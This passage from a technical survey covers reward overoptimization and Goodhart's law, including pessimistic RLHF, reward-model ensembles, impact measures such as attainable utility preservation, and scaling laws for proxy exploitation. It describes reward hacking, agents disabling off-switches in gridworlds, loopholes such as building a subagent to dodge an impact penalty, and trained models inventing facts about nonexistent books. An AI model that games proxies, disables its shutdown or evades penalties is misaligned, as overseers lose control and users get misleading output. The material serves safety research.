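| Common, bad | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 0% |

The average true reward is 0.26 for the base model, 0.20 for the KL policy and 0.48 for the chi-squared policy. No method could be expected to find the rare good answer, but the data cover the decent answer well, and the KL policy still loses much of that answer's value. A better choice of $\beta$ would raise the KL policy's average to 0.42, but Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated case in which no choice of $\beta$ works.

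They prove that with $n$ comparisons, their method's shortfall from any chosen policy $\pi^*$ shrinks like $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$. For methods without pessimism, the shortfall depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The proof assumes that the model can represent the optimal penalized policy and that people choose between answers by a particular logistic rule. The bound also includes a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 485 million for $R=10$, so it shows how the shortfall shrinks as $n$ grows but not how much data a real project needs.

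In Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, the reward model is fixed, with a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ on the base model's answers. No method can guarantee a shortfall below $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$ from every policy with coverage up to $C$, if $C$ is at least 16. For best-of-$N$ sampling, leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

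$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

More samples are more likely to include a good answer, but also a badly overrated one. Even with the best $N$, the guarantee scales with $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ instead of $\varepsilon$. If the error $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, which is ten times larger.

Their alternative uses the $N$ samples to calculate a cut-off score, then accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. This approximates the chi-squared policy. Drawing more samples improves the approximation without making the policy greedier, so the guarantee does not get worse as $N$ grows.

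The next table shows the relative change in accuracy on grade-school mathematics for the small model Phi-3-Mini, with 8,192 samples per question.

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism clearly helped only with the weakest reward model. It also had an advantage in the comparison, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for each case but did not tune $N$. They suspect that best-of-$N$ did well because each answer was either right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts little difference between the two methods.

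Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty cannot tell a good rare answer from an overrated one.

### When several reward models agree

An ensemble of reward models can estimate uncertainty separately for each answer. Models trained on the same comparisons should agree where the data determine the score and may differ elsewhere. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies all three to invented scores for three answers, with the third method subtracting 0.25 times the variance.

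| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5, 15 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

The mean ranks B above A because a single model overrates B, while the two cautious rules rank A above B. All three rules rank C highest because every model overrates it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization, especially when the models differed in their pretraining and not only in their fine-tuning. Some reward hacking survived because all the models had similar errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy optimal for the biased average reward, however many models it contains.

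Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much disagreement can reveal. They treat each judge's score as the true quality, plus a fixed offset for the prompt, plus an error that varies with the answer. Suppose $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, and share the same offset. The variance of the ensemble's mean error $\bar e$ and the average disagreement $D$, which is the variance of the scores around their mean, are

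$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

These add up to $\sigma^2$. For judges of a given accuracy, more disagreement therefore goes with a more accurate ensemble, because independent errors cancel when averaged. Disagreement can still flag individual answers where the judges' errors are unusually large. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging eight judges is about as accurate as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and adding more judges never exceeds the accuracy of two independent ones.

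Shared error is impossible to detect from the scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, the scores are the same as if the answer were one point better and the judges had not made that error. The designers need an outside measure of quality to tell the two cases apart.

Selection then amplifies whatever error the judges share. If the errors are light-tailed and $v$ bounds the spread of the mean error in the sub-Gaussian sense, the best of $K$ answers by ensemble score has an expected overstatement of at most

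$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

apart from the offset. Its true quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice that on average. This bound has the same form as the KL ceiling, since best-of-$K$ sampling has a KL divergence of roughly $\log K$. With normal errors, $\sigma=1$ and $K=1{,}000$, it is 3.7 for one judge, 2.8 for eight judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.3 for eight independent judges.

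The bound also holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores, provided the errors remain centred and light-tailed conditional on the search's full history. Training a policy against the judges may violate this condition.

Measuring the shared error is difficult because the outside measure usually has errors too. Noise in that measure affects the estimated error of every judge equally, so it looks exactly like a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab remove this noise by using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They multiply the errors estimated with one measure by those estimated with the other, so the noise averages out.

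They turned this into a certificate for mathematics problems, with a check of the exact answer as one of the measures. The certificate was valid but useless, because with 80 pairs of answers the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimated variance was 0.017. They estimate that a useful certificate would need around 100,000 pairs.

In a test on 120 problems with 32 answers each, selecting answers by the mean score of five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge did on average. The mean score also overstated the quality of the chosen answers by less. Neither using the lowest score nor penalizing variance clearly beat using the mean. But the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed real differences.

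### Does Bayesian uncertainty suffice?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent could avoid Goodhart's law simply by being uncertain about its objective. Stuart Armstrong has argued that it could, if it represented that uncertainty and maximized expected utility. Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian estimates defeat at least the regressional variant, but withdraws the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and concludes that they do not fully defeat even that variant.

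If the prior is correct, a Bayesian estimate discounts high proxy scores, so the option with the highest estimate is, on average, as good as estimated.

An agent that is uncertain about its true objective may still behave as if it were certain. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, distinguishes linear from diminishing returns. Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide between happiness and beauty, and thinks there is a 60% chance that only happiness matters and a 40% chance that only beauty does. If returns are linear, it should spend everything on happiness, as it would if it were sure. If value instead grows with the square root of the amount, it should spend about 69 units on happiness and 31 on beauty, so its uncertainty protects the less likely value.

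One alternative to maximizing expected utility, mentioned in a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which different moral views are represented.

The harder problem is a prior that excludes the truth. In the earlier example, the proxy equals the true score, which has a standard deviation of 0.8, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. The agent's best estimate of the true score is 0.64 times the proxy score. If, unknown to the agent, one option in 10,000 has a glitch that raises the standard deviation of its noise to 10, then an option with a proxy score of 10 almost certainly has the glitch. Its true score is about 0.06 on average, but the agent expects 6.4.

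Testing on a sample of ordinary options would probably miss the glitch, as with the overrated string of text. But if the prior had assigned glitches even a one-in-a-billion probability, the agent would have recognized this one, because ordinary noise produces a score of 10 far more rarely than that.

*AISC team report* argues that real agents will often have bad priors because priors are hard to specify. Designers also tend to have little data about the true value of the actions that look best, so the agent relies on its prior most where nobody has checked it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design, too, cannot perform well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For example, if their robot saw terrain only as colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what its designer wants.

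Worst-case planning does not remove this dependence, because it protects only against possibilities the agent considers. If every lava weight sampled in the first example had been between 0 and 20, the short route's worst case would have been 6 points, and the cautious robot would have driven into the lava.

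## Impact measures and limits on change to the world

An *impact measure* penalizes an agent for changing the world, or its own future options, relative to some baseline. Designers hope it will help even against dangers the agent fails to consider. The penalty applies to both familiar and unfamiliar behaviour. If the proxy is wrong, people should at least be able to correct the mistake.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) models the problem as a game in which the AI acts before a person tells it the true objective. The AI does best by staying able to pursue a range of plausible objectives. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, because its designers can correct the reward the next day, but correcting the reward won't restore an expensive machine that the robot has broken.

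Limiting impact is a weaker aim than making a proxy trustworthy, because a policy can have a low impact and still lie outside the region where the proxy is reliable. For example, a penalty on lost options would do little to prevent a policy from blocking the highway ramp with cars, since the cars can drive off again a minute later.

### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the penalty into parts that designers can choose separately. At each step the agent receives

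$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is a weight. Designers could set a fixed budget for deviation instead. A weight is more flexible, because a strict ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, however much people wanted one.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it also penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent reduces its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

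The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. In the inaction world the vase is broken, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase survives. Its best plan is to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

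*Stepwise inaction* compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Each change is then penalized only once, and undoing it later doesn't remove the penalty. An immediate comparison misses delayed effects. For example, a vase that the agent has just put on a conveyor belt is still whole one step later, even if it will eventually fall off and break. To catch such effects, the agent has to simulate both branches forward, doing nothing further in each, and compare the results.

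Even then, doing nothing can be a bad default. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash that would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

### Measuring the deviation

An obvious measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. However, this *unreachability* measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of access over all states:

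$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Here $R(s;x)$ is how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. Without discounting, it is 1 if the agent can reach $x$ for certain and 0 if it can't reach $x$ at all.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set $G$ of auxiliary goals, which can be random. If $V_g(s)$ is the most reward that the agent could earn from state $s$ under goal $g$, the deviation is

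$$d_{AU}(s;s')=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\big|V_g(s')-V_g(s)\big|.$$

The grid below works like one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds. The robot (R) can push the box (B) but not pull it, and has to reach the goal (G). It gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each move.

```
######
#.R###
#.B..#
##...#
###.G#
######
```

The short route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. The long route goes around to the left and pushes the box to the right. The robot can bring the box back but ends up on the other side of it, so neither push is fully reversible.

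At the start, the robot can reach 60 arrangements of itself and the box. AUP is given six auxiliary goals, one for each square where the box can end up. Each is worth 1 point if the robot can still get the box to that square. The table treats the goal as an ordinary square that the robot can leave.

| | Push down | Push right |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 45 | 43 |
| Arrangements still reachable | 10 | 47 |
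| Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Attainable utility | 0.83 | 0.17 |

With unreachability, the robot doesn't take the long route at any weight. With relative reachability and a stepwise baseline, it takes the long route for any weight between about 3.2 and 198. At lower weights it pushes the box into the corner, and at higher weights it stays where it is.

The experiments scored desired behaviour as 1 and undesired behaviour as 0. Unreachability scored 0 in the box world with every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility had nearly perfect scores in the box, sushi and vase worlds when combined with stepwise inaction. But Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each test by looking at the true performance score, which designers of a real system would not have.

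### AUP in small worlds and large ones

The full AUP reward scales the penalty by the agent's current abilities:

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_g\big|Q_g(s,a)-Q_g(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_g Q_g(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $Q_g(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could earn under goal $g$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because of off-switches. An agent that disables its off-switch gains options compared with being switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it.

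Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid trapping a box, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
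| AUP, inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, no simulation of later steps | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Full AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The version of relative reachability tested here used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted changes the way AUP does, so the table is better evidence for those two choices than for using auxiliary goals.

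The off-switch test shows why simulating later steps matters. The test uses a discount factor of 0.996, so staying on forever is worth 250 points to a goal that rewards being on. If the agent disables the switch one step before it has to, comparing that action with a single step of inaction gives a change from 249 to 250, a penalty of 1. Simulating further ahead shows the true difference of about 250.

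Five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in the box world. Turner and colleagues infer that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is correlated with its ability to achieve others, so preserving that ability for a few arbitrary goals tends to preserve it for the right one too.

These worlds are tiny, and *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test. It concluded that both methods needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid where cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for making or removing certain patterns. A separate side-effect score measures damage to green cells, which does not affect the reward.

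Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the goal's reward. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Make patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
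| Make patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Make patterns, new cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | Similar | About 75% |

A simpler penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state often prevented more damage, but the agent earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. AUP is more lenient towards changes that the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can travel between two states in at most $k$ steps each way, then the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between those states by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$. With their discount factor of 0.97 and $k=3$, that is 2.9 points out of a possible 33.

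In SafeLife, using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of the pattern in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation. They tested the agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to increase with the number of environments. They warn developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

### Loopholes and costs

The choice of auxiliary goals can reverse the penalty's ranking of actions. In the box grid, each of the six goals used alone ranks the two pushes correctly, except the goal of getting the box into the corner, which puts no penalty on pushing it there. A contributor to the forum discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* expects random goals to do badly in the real world, because they would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Designers could limit what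 the agent perceives, but then it might miss poisonous gas in a room. The contributor would rather choose goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, and thinks this is easier than teaching an agent human values in full.

A capable agent might also evade the measure by building a machine that restrains it whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal. It could then gain power without any change in its measured abilities. Turner proposed using the agent's own reward as the auxiliary goal, since the measure would then rise whenever the agent got better at pursuing its own goal. Stuart Armstrong replied that the agent could build a second agent that restrains the first and pursues the reward instead. Turner largely accepted this objection.

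If nothing else in the world is changing, the unscaled stepwise penalties add up to at least the penalty for making the whole change at once, so an agent can't lower its total penalty by going slowly. With AUP's scaling, it can. Suppose each action makes an agent 1% more capable than doing nothing would. After 1,000 actions it is about 21,000 times as capable, yet the penalties add up to only $10\lambda$, compared with about $21{,}000\lambda$ for a single jump. A fixed scale would prevent this. Measuring from the start would too, but it brings back offsetting.

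Almost any action also has large effects that nobody can predict. Taking a different route to work may change which people are born. People hold each other responsible only for predictable effects, but an agent held to the same standard might deliberately cause harm through unpredictable ones. The same contributor suggests limiting how well the agent can model its effects, though this would make the agent less useful.

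Rohin Shah's objection, quoted in the discussion, also concerns usefulness. Shah doubts that an impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the system do useful work. One reply is that the penalty discourages large impacts without forbidding them, so a valuable enough result can justify one. The penalty may be poorly calibrated, though. Curing a disease changes what people can do in many ways, and AUP penalizes improvements as well as damage. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of penalizing gains, but agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch in most of their off-switch tests with the inaction baseline.

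Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives impact a smaller role, with an extension of AUP as one of five objectives in strict order of priority. The other four are deference to people, keeping the off-switch accessible, truthfulness and the task itself.

### Loosening the limit

The agent does nothing if the weight is too high and acts as an ordinary maximizer if it is too low. AUP agents in the gridworlds never finished their task when $\lambda$ was above 1, and in SafeLife they stopped moving at high weights. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent behaves effectively. In the box grid, a designer using relative reachability might start at 300 and divide by three each time. The robot would stand still at first, then take the safe route at the next four settings before it pushed the box into the corner.

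Turner later worked out when such a gap exists. In a simplified version, proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has zero score and zero impact. A satisfactory plan has score $u$ and impact $i$, and every catastrophe has at least $k$ times that impact. The agent maximizes its score minus $\beta$ times its impact.

- The satisfactory plan beats doing nothing once $\beta$ falls below $u/i$.
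- A catastrophe cannot beat doing nothing until $\beta$ falls below $1/(ki)$.

The first threshold is $ku$ times the second. With $u=0.5$ and $k=10$, the weights at which the agent acts but no catastrophic plan is optimal span a factor of five, so a designer who halves the weight each time cannot skip over that range.

The argument depends on the impact measure rating every catastrophe as having far more impact than a satisfactory plan. A loophole such as Armstrong's would remove this gap between them, and so would a task that requires a large impact. The gap is also relative, so the initial weight has to be strict enough in absolute terms. Turner suggests setting the scale by the impact of something harmless, such as making one paperclip. Someone also has to recognize a satisfactory plan and stop there. Abram Demski dislikes giving people a slider with safety at one end and capability at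 the other and hoping they leave it near the safe end.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically. Their penalty has the same form as AUP's, but it compares scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models, with the scores they give a cautious baseline action. After each step the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

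where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. They prove that average harm ends up at or below $\alpha$ in any sequence of situations, provided that the baseline action is always harmless and a high enough weight always selects it.

They tested the method on two text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tracks ethical violations such as theft and deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

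| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline action only | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

Violations stayed close to the targets. The loosest target did not reduce reward in the first game, but it reduced reward by about a fifth in the second. Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, and its counts determined both the baseline action and the changes in weight. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can be tuned well when something measures the harm after every step. Designers who have only a proxy lack this measurement.

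Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed weight of 0.2 in a gridworld where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. Over 70 steps, the adjustable agent did less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), when it explored almost twice as many squares. On these figures, it timed its activity better but did slightly more harm in total.

Overman and Bayati's rule lowers the weight after every harmless step, so it finds the limit by occasionally crossing it. That is acceptable for small, frequent harms. They say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, where even one crossing may be unacceptable.

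### Limiting impact or limiting optimization

Jeremy Gillen, who proposed choosing a quantilizer's $q$ from measured error, regards impact measures as a treatment for one particularly bad symptom. He sees the underlying problem as selection for errors in the proxy, which can be addressed directly by limiting optimization. Demski also prefers such limits, because an agent with an impact penalty may still search as hard as it can for plans that score well on an imperfect measure. That search will tend to find any flaw in the measure, and a flawed penalty could even make the agent's objective worse.

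Demski concedes that impact measures have one advantage over quantilizers. A quantilizer can cause a catastrophe through negligence, while a low-impact agent would try hard to avoid one. This matters most when people often do irreversible damage, because a quantilizer would reproduce that damage but an impact measure would penalize it however common it was.

Another researcher suggested checking whether the criticisms of impact measures also apply to limits on optimization. Gillen replied that most do not, except for the worry that a system could gradually drift off course. But the objection about usefulness seems to apply too, since quantilizers that rank whole plans also rarely produce ambitious ones.

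## Measuring where reward models stop tracking quality

Limiting optimization requires knowing how much is too much. For language models, researchers have measured this by optimizing against a reward model and recording when quality starts to fall. Collecting human judgments for so many measurements is too expensive, so most experiments use a stand-in for the true objective.

### A reward model in place of people

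In 2022, Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 models to develop a method that later studies followed. They replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies. As they optimized a language model against each proxy, they tracked the score the large reward model gave the language model's answers, usually called the *gold* score. They normalized the gold scores so that the language model started with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

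They optimized either by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves it alone and keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ is easy to work out. If no two answers tie, the percentile $u$ of a random answer's proxy score is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ answers falls below $u$ only if all of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density relative to the base is $nu^{n-1}$. Under best-of-$n$, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, which gives

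$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(nu^{n-1})\big]=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero for every $n$.

The formula's value grows slowly with $n$, so strong selection requires many answers. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-$n$ sampling would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10 nats.

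Measuring the true score at each $n$ is cheaper than it sounds, because one batch of answers serves for every $n$. OpenAI's method takes $N$ answers, ranks them by proxy score from worst to best, and writes $V_i$ for the true score of the answer with rank $i$. That answer wins in a random group of $n$ if it is in the group and the other $n-1$ members all rank below it. Averaging over all possible groups gives

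$$\hat V_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,V_i.$$

Suppose four answers, ordered from lowest to highest proxy score, have true scores of 1, 3, 6 and 2. For groups of two, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, and the estimate is 3.5. The estimates for groups of one, three and four are 3, 3 and 2, so $n=2$ is best. The estimate is least reliable when $n$ is close to $N$, because it then depends on very few answers.

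### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score $R$ follows a simple curve in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The curve differs between the two methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and depend on the method and the proxy. The slope of the first curve is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. It returns to zero at twice that $d$, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. This second formula cannot hold near $d=0$, where its slope becomes infinite.

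Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it still fit when they checked it up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. As the number of parameters grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, and for reinforcement learning $\alpha$ hardly changed. The peak for reinforcement learning depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so raising the ratio from 3 to 4 multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by 7.4.

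More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters reduced how much it gained from optimization but left the peak at nearly the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

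### Newer models and more data

Some later methods train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments stand in for true quality. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve, fit about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

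Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak should depend on the amount of data. In their model, the true scores of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

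The first limit is the KL ceiling for light-tailed scores. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Nothing is known about the rest. On average, the best of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean.

More data therefore raises the second limit slowly. If every answer suits every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with $\log(pM)$, or about 2.3 more nats for each tenfold increase in data. A larger budget cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

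They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The tests covered best-of-$n$ sampling and reweighted samples but no actual training, so they provide little evidence about whether a trained model would peak at the recommended budget.

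Under current training practice, the gold score may never fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models with a KL penalty and averaged two reward models to get the gold score. In one run, the gold score stopped rising at step 370 of 600 and stayed flat. Across the four pairings of language model and proxy, between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain had no matching gold gain. If the proxy's only error were independent normal noise, this share would stay constant during training, but in the run that levelled off it rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end.

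The plateau hid large changes in behaviour. Neither proxy could check facts, but the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained against it invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in at least 97% of tests. Models trained against the Llama proxy learned to explain how to look things up. The two language models trained this way left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before training.

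As in 2022, better proxies helped. With best-of-64 sampling, the unmatched share of the gain fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

### Choosing how hard to select

A designer who can obtain some true scores can look for the peak directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* treats quality as a function $r(u)$ of an answer's proxy percentile. At the best $n$, the slope of the average true score is zero:

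$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

Its algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates $r$ from a sample of answers with both scores and solves this equation.

Suppose quality equals the percentile, except in the top fraction $\varepsilon$, where the proxy is badly wrong and quality is zero. The average quality is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1},$$

which peaks near $n=1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If the flaw covers 5% of answers, the best $n$ is 4, and if it covers 0.01%, the best $n$ is about 100. Stronger selection depends on an ever smaller group of answers. With $n=100$, over 99% of the selected answers come from the top 5% by proxy score. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that accuracy among the best answers matters more than average accuracy.

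*Soft* best-of-$n$ sampling offers finer control by drawing $n$ answers and picking one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$, where $U$ is the proxy score. A $\lambda$ of zero gives a random pick, and a very large $\lambda$ gives ordinary best-of-$n$. In a test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the proxy was correct except for the top 5%, where true quality fell as the proxy score rose. With a tuned $\lambda$, the average true score was about 10% higher than under ordinary best-of-$n$ once $n$ reached about 50.

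A calibration sample can easily miss a rare flaw like the overrated string of text. The designer would then conclude that more selection always helps.

Tuning also works best when there is only one peak, but the paper's theorem that the curve turns at most once does not always hold for best-of-$n$. Suppose quality is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.01%, and zero otherwise. Average quality rises from 0.40 at $n=1$ to 0.60 at $n=3$, falls to 0.01 at $n=100$, then rises to nearly 1 at $n=100{,}000$. The theorem holds for best-of-$n$ when quality itself rises and falls at most once as the percentile increases.

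### Weights, selection and prompts

Designers can also optimize the instructions a model receives, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares with training and selection. A short edit to a prompt can change behaviour greatly, so limiting the edit's length does not limit KL divergence. In one production system, a revised prompt copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanation quality rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

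The paper also gives a model with only five possible outputs, small enough to calculate everything exactly.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

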